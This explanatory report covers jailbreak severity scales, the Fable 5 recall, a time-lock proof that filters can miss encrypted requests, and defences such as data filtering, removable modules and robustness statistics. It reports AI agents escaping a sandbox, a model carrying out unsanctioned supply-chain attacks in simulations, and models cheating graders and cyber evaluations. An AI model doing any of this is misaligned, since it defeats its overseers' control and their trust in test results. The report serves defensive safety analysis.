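Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma's article that the recall might also make AI companies less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. Amazon's researchers had looked for a bypass and reported it to the developer, as safety teams want outsiders to do. If a company can lose its main product within two days of such a report, other companies may invite fewer people to look for bypasses.

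### A scale for rating bypasses

After the recall, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is meant to give companies and governments a common way to describe how bad a bypass is. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

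| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of an expert's time |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

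Two rules can override the addition. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass rates 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Assessors may also raise the provisional level, for example because a particular output is dangerous in itself or because no fix is near, but they may not lower it, so a company can't argue an embarrassing bypass down from high to medium.

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose someone had bypassed a model's safeguards in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, and the bypass would have rated as severe. Assessors could have raised the rating further, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so. If someone got a model to find the same flaw today, the capability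 gain and the rating would both be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

Amazon's bypass would probably score 0 on the scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic thus drafted a standard giving little weight to the kind of bypass that had put it under controls for 18 days. The principle is still sound for deciding whether to withdraw a particular model, since a recall prevents little harm if attackers can switch to another one.

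The zero rule is riskier when assessors have seen only a few examples of what a bypass can do. They might stop scoring because the first outputs were harmless, before anyone had tested how much more the technique unlocked. A moving baseline also matters to people who want to slow the whole industry. As more companies release models with strong hacking abilities, each new bypass adds less to what attackers already have, so its rating falls even though the total danger may be rising.

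A few days earlier, CNAS proposed a similar scale. It also has four axes, but one is whether a bypass works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. Responses would range from a patch, through identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. An advantage of this plan is that developers would not grade their own failures.

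In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft. Officials reportedly finalised the government's separate framework for reviewing new models in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework specifies how serious a bypass must be to stop a release.

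### Whether a narrow bypass justifies withdrawal

Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow bypass, new releases would "essentially halt". Test results support this. Testers found narrow bypasses even in Fable 5, and CNAS notes that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A rule that any bypass stops a release would in practice prohibit releases. Some advocates of stopping might welcome that, but they would do better to argue for a prohibition directly than for a rule that treats trivial and catastrophic findings alike.

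According to Herrera and Nolan, officials reportedly insisted during the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass. The government lifted the controls without getting them, on the same day that Anthropic repeated that full resistance to bypass was probably impossible.

A more workable test is whether a bypass gives attackers substantially more than they can get elsewhere, and whether the company can contain it while the model stays in service. On the published evidence, Amazon's bypass did not justify a recall under that test. But officials did not have all of that evidence on 12 June. They had a warning from one of Anthropic's investors about a model whose unrestricted form Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public. Suspending access for a few days while CAISI tried the same tasks on other models would have been a defensible precaution. Anthropic said on the day of the order that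 it had already matched the results with GPT-5.5, so the comparison need not have taken long. Keeping Fable 5 from the public until July is much harder to justify.

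## Methods that do not depend on recognising a harmful request

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back by training its classifier to recognise one more bypass technique. Someone may well find another, and there are theoretical reasons to think that no filter can catch everything. Five other approaches don't rely on spotting harmful requests. Developers can keep dangerous material out of training, confine it to removable parts of the network, make a model resist retraining, restrict access to verified users, or prove mathematically that a system has certain properties.

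### Why a filter may have a ceiling

A filter has to check every request, so companies want it to need much less computing than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference can allow harmful requests that no such filter can detect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to make but slow to solve.

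In the standard time-lock puzzle, the maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n and picks another number, r. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, which is the remainder when r is squared t times in a row and the result is divided by n. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

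Suppose someone encrypts a harmful request, using as the key the solution to a puzzle that takes t steps to solve, and disguises the result as ordinary text. A filter with time for far fewer than t steps can't decrypt the request. Ball and colleagues proved that it also can't distinguish the disguised text from innocent text, so it has to let both through or block both. The model behind the filter has time for all t steps, so it can decrypt the request and carry it out.

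The theorem proves only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues designed theirs to find and obey locked requests, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem does not estimate how long an expert would need to get past a real classifier on an ordinary model. It also assumes that the filter sits outside the model. Neither Anthropic's probe nor self-assessment fits that assumption, because the probe reads the model's internal activity and in self-assessment the model judges its own conversations.

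A companion result covers filters on answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, and it concerns answers whose harm is extremely hard to work out. Ball and colleagues defend studying contrived cases by pointing to a flaw in Ethereum, a blockchain platform. The flaw once looked like a theoretical curiosity, but in 2016 a thief used it to steal more than $60 million.

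Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A model can't recite facts it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data and then training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

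Software searched every document for terms from a list of biological keywords. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this check. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training, and the team kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

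O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the usual multiple-choice test, against 25% for random guessing, so they built harder versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that scored each answer separately, which prevented them from comparing the options. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

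The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining much better than models with other protections. Earlier methods had failed within several hundred steps or fewer, while the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

The models' main weakness was that they could still use facts they had not learned in training. When the team put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences held against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the facts. This weakness matters less if an attacker could easily find and read the facts without the model, and more if the model can connect findings that the attacker would not understand.

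Data filtering may become more or less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and phrases works better than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size. It also warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than biological knowledge, because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for another purpose. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability was rising with further training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general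 coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on building working attacks against recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that the new model would otherwise have shown.

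This isn't a fair test of O'Brien and colleagues' approach, because K3.1 Pro was built by further training K3, which had already learned from unfiltered text. Moonshot also had a more modest goal, which was to avoid extending what attackers can do with freely available models. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That rule is reasonable for a single release, but the level it permits rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, so it does little to limit hacking ability over time.

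### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering dangerous text out of training data requires developers to label it correctly, and they often can't. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one biology classifier, set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, was wrong about more than half of those it flagged. The paper proposes keeping dangerous text in the training data but controlling which part of the network stores what the model learns from it.

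For each example, training calculates how to adjust every parameter. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small group of parameters for biology. When an example was labelled as biology, the software adjusted only that group. When an example was labelled as another subject, the software switched the group off, so the rest of the network learned to process such examples without it. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

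The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved group specialises in a subject, unlabelled text about that subject mostly adjusts the same group. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, though training on general knowledge was 6% slower. The model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to relearn the biology, which was no better than strict filtering. A model treated with a common method of erasing knowledge after training needed only 13 million.

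Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each one on or off, so a single training run produces many versions of the model. When they left half of the training data unlabelled, a model trained with filtering still learned the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model with those modules switched off. Much of that 60% is probably general command of language.

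The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when dangerous and useful abilities overlap heavily.

Both methods require training a model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts whose use rises most when the model reads dangerous rather than general text. They trained the router to send dangerous text to the new experts, then removed those experts and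 erased some of the dangerous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model.

On a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on the biology test from 83.2% to 32.4%. General knowledge scores fell by about five points, mostly in biology and health. Putting the extra experts back raised the biology score to 80.8%, so a company could keep the full version for trusted users and publish the version without them.

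The same approach may help with misconduct that a model learns during reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes test environments in which a model could cheat its grader. Developers confined the cheating to removable parameters, and after they removed those parameters, the model didn't cheat. In five of the environments, penalising the cheating could not eliminate it. These are toy settings, but the result matters because most other work on removing dangerous abilities concerns misuse by people.

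### Making open-weight models resist retraining

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it to restore what the developer removed. Researchers have tried to prevent this by erasing knowledge after training or by adjusting parameters so that the model relearns slowly. Neither approach works well yet.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with nine ways of erasing knowledge. Several of the nine damaged the model so badly that it could barely solve school maths problems. The best of the nine on Qwen3.5 cut the biology score to 44.1%. The team then trained the model on another 250 million tokens of ordinary data, with the life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. This undid nearly nine-tenths of the protection, although the training was not intended to. A hospital or business that adapted such a model for its own work could remove the safeguard by accident.

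After the same training, the model with removable experts scored 42.8%. But the developers had trained it with those experts attached and removed them afterwards, which also removed much of the biology it had relearned. The result suggests that a developer can keep improving a model without making it dangerous again. It doesn't show how long the public version would withstand somebody who downloads it and retrains it without those experts. Another of the three models in the study, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55% even though its experts were also attached during training and removed afterwards.

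Filtering training data is still the best-supported protection, but the attacks used to test it were small. The heaviest retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which a keen hobbyist could manage. A frontier open-weight model is hundreds of times larger and would cost much more to retrain, but a criminal group or a government could probably afford it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

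Developers rarely measure this resistance before release. The same survey found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile retraining beforehand. Researchers have also used such different attacks and measures that it is hard to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of "reproducible and realistic evaluation" and applies a standard set of tests to 21 open-weight models.

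### Giving dangerous abilities only to verified users

A security professional and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words. Anthropic writes that the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. An identity check can provide that information, which even a better reading of the request can't reveal.

The approved partners who use Mythos 5 lose little useful ability. But independent researchers and small hospitals that don't qualify can't use the model to write exploits or find flaws that other widely available models miss, even though they may need security help more than large companies do.

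Access control fails when a vetted person misuses the model, when someone steals an account, or when the vetting is poor. The weak screening of Anthropic's contractors shows how easily poor vetting can happen. Vetting users also gives little protection against a misaligned model, which could cause harm during a legitimate task.

A serious enough bypass of Fable 5 could still give the public some of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5's users. Removable modules could address this by removing abilities from the public model instead of relying on it to refuse. If a company switched off the cybersecurity module for everyone except verified users, someone who bypassed the public version's safeguards would reach a model that lacked much of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar limit for biology, in which a filtered model could consult a restricted database only when working for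 a trusted user.

### Proving that a system is safe

A more ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that a system will not behave in certain ways. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification.

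Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees. Nora Ammann, who now directs it, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that it also aimed to persuade the world that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it. She writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

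The programme has changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA cancelled plans to fund specialised AI systems because general frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

Machine-checked proof already works for some software. A small trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not just the cases someone tests. In a US defence research programme, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work as systems grew, but AI is now much better at writing them. Dalrymple's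 leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

A proof can sometimes cover a neural network too. Engineers look for a certificate, such as a quantity that provably falls at every step and so shows that a power grid will settle after a disturbance. A certificate may be very hard to find but easy to check, so an AI can search for one without anyone having to trust the AI.

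But the proof only shows that the system meets its specification. Suppose engineers prove that a firewall drops every message from an unapproved machine. An attacker can still get in by taking over an approved machine, or the hardware may not behave as the engineers assumed. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

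This is much harder for a general-purpose model. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "does not help anyone build a weapon", because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and does next. For now, proofs can do more to protect the systems a model might attack than to guarantee the model's behaviour. They could also strengthen sandboxes. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through previously unknown software flaws, and a verified sandbox might have held them if its specification had covered those routes.

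### Which methods are ready

| Approach | Whom it stops | Cost in useful ability | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Users seeking missing facts, and people who retrain the model on a small budget | Little in other subjects, more for specialists | Usable for factual knowledge, weak for hacking |
| Removable parts | Users of the public version | A few points of general knowledge, mostly in nearby subjects | Promising experiments below frontier size |
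| Resistance added after training | At best, people who make little effort to retrain | Slight to ruinous, depending on the method | Unreliable |
| Verified access | Anonymous criminals, but not insiders or account thieves | None for approved users, total for everyone else | In commercial use |
| Mathematical proof | Any attacker, human or AI, within the limits of the specification | Little for the model, but verified software costs more to build | Works for critical software, not for a frontier model's general conduct |

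Companies could adopt several of these methods now if they accepted the expense and the drawbacks. Verified access requires staff and identity checks, and a company must be willing to turn customers away. Filtering biological data takes little computing power, but a company has to do it before training and accept a model that is less useful to biologists. Open-weight developers could test resistance to retraining before every release, which would cost very little compared with training the model. Governments and infrastructure companies can also pay for verified software without waiting for AI companies to act.

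Other methods need more research. Developers don't yet know whether removable parts would work at frontier scale or survive heavy reinforcement learning. No method reliably stops a determined, well-funded person from retraining an open-weight model. Mathematicians can't specify good conduct in general, no matter how quickly AI can write proofs. Hacking may be the hardest case, because companies want models that program extremely well, and nobody has found a way to remove most of a model's hacking skill while keeping its programming skill.

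## What would show that a safeguard resists bypass

No method available to companies today stops every attacker, so a promise to wait until safeguards are robust means little without a way to test robustness. The test has to specify an attacker and a harm, set a tolerable failure rate, and measure how much effort persistent attackers need to bypass the safeguard. Someone also has to use the results to argue how much danger there is in the real world, and decide in advance what would make the company withdraw the model.

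### The attacker, the harm and the tolerable rate

A safeguard that stops a lone amateur may do nothing against an intelligence agency. The UK AI Security Institute's February 2025 guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, therefore asks developers to turn each usage rule into a requirement. For example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use by a stated kind of attacker. Developers should then list their safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough.

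*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and can spend less than $30,000. It counts an attempt as serious if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specified route. This definition excludes governments, organised criminals and trained scientists, so a company worried about them needs a separate test with more capable testers.

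Misalignment also needs its own test, because testing how well a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't measure whether it takes unsanctioned actions. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A company can set a tolerable failure rate by working backwards from the harm, as aviation does. Aviation's general objective is less than one accident per 10 million flying hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours.

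The same reasoning works for an AI model. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse it, and each makes 100 attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the company should expect about one success a year. That may be acceptable if a success means a convincing scam email, but not if it means usable help with a pathogen. For the company to expect only one success per century, no more than one attempt in 10 million could succeed.

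### Why fixed tests mislead

Developers often test a safeguard by running a fixed set of known attacks and counting how many succeed, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had almost never failed in their original tests.

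*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) measured how much difference repeated attempts at bypass make. The researchers protected two small open-weight models with defences that need no retraining. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and another marks the user's text as material to read rather than instructions to obey. The layered defence combines these two and also has the model check its own answer in a separate context. The researchers tried 300 harmful behaviours once each with fixed prompts, then had another AI model attack the same behaviours with up to ten attempts at each.

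| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed test | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed test | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marked text | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, with the largest rise on an undefended model. The layered defence did best on both models but still failed on 45% of behaviours with Qwen. It also refused more harmless questions worded to look harmful, by 10 percentage points on Qwen and 18 on Llama.

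The fixed test could also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the reminder and the marked text looked equally good in that test, but after ten attempts the marked text failed nearly twice as often as the reminder.

Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 behaviours, an attacker that could see the model's replies defeated the layered defence on 48, and one that could not see them defeated it on 41. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little. Limiting how often someone can try might help more, but a test that allows only one attempt can't measure that benefit.

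These percentages don't apply to frontier models, which have far stronger safeguards than the two small models in the study, which ran on a home computer's graphics card. Real attackers can also make more than ten attempts, so the figures are minimums even for the models tested. But the fixed test overstated how well the safeguards resisted bypass in all eight comparisons, which is a good reason not to base a release decision on a fixed test.

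An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer by repeating a question without rewording it, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models without using any bypass. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions when each was sampled 10,000 times.

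### The statistics of rare failure

If each attempt to bypass a safeguard succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attacker can automate 300 attempts, so a safeguard that blocks 99% of them offers little protection unless the company notices the failed attempts and bans the account.

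The same formula shows how much a test with no failures proves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

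The public bounty programme for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal bypass in about 100,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of what attackers do, the success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. But at a rate of 3 in 100,000, the next 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result for software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run without failure for a time t₀ should put the chance that it runs without failure for a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

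Researchers can sometimes measure rare failures with fewer trials. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model, which gave harmful answers more often, and sampled answers from it. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the estimate holds only for one exact wording of a question, and harmless-looking changes to it could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu (2026) also warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such methods can wrongly estimate the rate of the rarest failures as zero.

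The 3/n bound assumes that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, so it does not hold against an attacker who invents a new method. Suppose testers make 300,000 attempts using every method they know, and every attempt fails. If somebody then invents a method that works half the time, those tests provide no information about it, and neither would another million attempts with the old methods. The inventor can also reuse the method or share it, so one discovery may lead to thousands of successes.

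A related problem affects tests of what AI agents can do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers evaluations that split a dangerous task into steps and start the agent several times at each one. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten trials at each. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

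Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. A low average success rate is not enough either, because a hidden factor, such as a universal bypass, might make every step succeed together. If that happens 1% of the time and every step fails otherwise, a two-step task succeeds 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the steps were independent.

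### Putting a price on a bypass

Someone will probably get past any safeguard eventually, so it may be more useful to measure how much effort a bypass takes than whether one is possible. Cryptographers already describe the strength of a system by its work factor, the computing effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that developers measure language models in a similar way, by adding up the arithmetic operations an attack uses and plotting the share of successful attacks against that total. If one model is bypassed on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts scores both as complete failures, though the second took roughly ten times the effort.

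Researchers tested three kinds of attack on open-weight models. In one model family, moving from 0.5 billion parameters to 7 billion raised the computing needed for a 50% success rate about 20-fold for the most compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8-fold for the least intensive. An attacker can choose the attack that needs the least computing, so the smaller increase matters more. Within a single model, the computing needed also varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm. More training did not always help, since an intermediate version of the open model Tulu 3 was harder to attack than the finished one.

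All these attacks needed very little compute. The attack that needed the least on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 23 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, which a high-end graphics processor can perform in under a second at full speed. For a well-defended frontier model, the attacker's main obstacles are more likely to be skilled work, lost accounts and the risk of getting caught, none of which this measure includes.

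A fuller price would convert everything a bypass requires to money. For example, a bypass might take 40 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, $1,000 of computing and 20 banned accounts that cost $50 each to replace. Clymer and colleagues' novice could afford the $6,000 total. The price could then fall sharply, because the expert could recover the $6,000 by selling the finished technique to 100 people for $60 each. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues' plan has the developer buy bypasses on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

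### From test results to real risk

Knowing how many hours or dollars it takes to bypass a safeguard isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Companies can use a safety case to connect that figure to the decision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In the simpler kind, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help with the harm in question. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low enough.

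Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, hired testers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each tester has succeeded with over time. Bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer lets them keep their accounts and adds a time penalty instead. The penalty is based on a separate team's estimate of how long a real attacker would need to recover from a ban.

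The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's project. An "uplift model" then uses this delay to estimate risk, combining the number of people who make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would cause.

This example uses invented figures. Suppose 20 novices a year begin a serious attempt, and 1 in 50 of those who finish the project with the model's help succeeds. Without safeguards, the project takes 60 days and half of the novices persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. If the safeguards add 90 days and only 1 in 20 novices persists for 150 days, the expected number falls to 0.02. If 0.01 attacks a year would have succeeded without any AI, the protected model adds 0.01 a year, or one success per century. A company with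 a limit of 0.02 extra successes a year could release the model.

The conclusion depends heavily on how many people give up. If 1 in 5 persisted for 150 days, the model would add 0.07 successes a year and exceed the limit. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers would keep trying, so experts would have to estimate the share who persist.

The safety case states what must be true for the estimate to hold. Its top claim, supported by narrower ones, is that the protected model adds no more than the permitted amount of expected harm.

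| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only through the route tested | Tests of its abilities, reviewed by experts | A route nobody considered |
| The testers are better at bypassing safeguards than the attackers | The company hires them for proven skill, pays large rewards for success and gives them no shares | An outsider invents a method they did not think of |
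| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Test conditions are close to real ones, and models seem unable to fake good behaviour reliably | A newer model that recognises tests |
| The company can act before the risk exceeds the limit | A written one-month deadline and simulations of a sudden bypass | Harm that takes only days |

The third claim has held up least well since Clymer and colleagues published their example in May 2025. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a hacking test is different from hiding a willingness to help a novice build a weapon, which a model would have little reason to do. But a company could no longer support this claim with a sentence about what models seem unable to do.

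The last claim sets a condition for withdrawal. Under Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer keeps testing after release and has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access if the forecast risk rises towards the limit. In one of their simulations, a universal bypass suddenly appears, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because a novice still needs time to finish the project. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary and that the method does not yet cover faster harms. The method therefore suits biological weapons better than hacking, where a criminal might use a bypass the same day.

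A written condition could have helped in the dispute over recalling Fable 5. Anthropic could have committed in advance to a deadline for each level of a severity scale like the one it later drafted, with shorter deadlines for bypasses that help with fast attacks.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Its main benefit is that critics can see the assumptions and challenge them one at a time. This works only if outsiders can see the safety case, since the company chooses the limit, the testers and many of the experts. In its guidance, the institute recommends letting third parties review the justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

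### How aviation and medicine decide

Aviation does not rely on testing alone to prove that a system meets its one-in-a-billion failure target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

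Regulators therefore also look at the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) advises that a single protective technique, such as a backup, is seldom adequate. It also advises designers to assume that further failures will follow the first during the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers also gain confidence by changing a trusted design a little at a time, so that most of the evidence from the old version still applies. Frontier developers lose much of this advantage when each model is far more capable than the last.

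AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so they can complete 300,000 trials without waiting centuries, if they can pay for them. But people who estimate aviation safety can assume that next year's hazards will be much like this year's. A company facing attackers can't assume this, because attackers can study a safeguard and invent new ways to bypass it.

Regulators approve drugs before all the side effects are known if the benefits justify the risk, and specialists keep looking for side effects once the drugs are on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases among a million users.

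*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an announcement that nobody has found a universal bypass. The announcement is very little evidence that a safeguard resists bypass unless it includes the number of testers, the hours they spent and their level of access.

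Medicine's approach works because most side effects harm one patient at a time and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. It is a reasonable model for safeguards against fraud or petty hacking. For a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, a company needs something closer to aviation's approach, which requires an argument about the design as well as a good test record.

### Candidate bars for release

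The lowest standard in common use is that no universal bypass is known. Anthropic says Fable 5 met this standard at launch. GPT-5.5 did not meet it in April 2026, because the UK institute found a universal bypass, so the standard would have required OpenAI to fix the problem before release. It would also have disqualified any model on which the institute's automated method for finding universal bypasses worked, until the developer found a defence. But a company is more likely to meet this standard if it doesn't search very hard for bypasses.

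A better version would require that independent experts with automated tools search for some minimum time, such as 1,000 hours, and find no universal bypass. Fable 5 might have passed for the harms its testers covered, since they spent thousands of hours on it. The models that experts bypassed within hours would fail, and most open-weight models would have little chance of passing.

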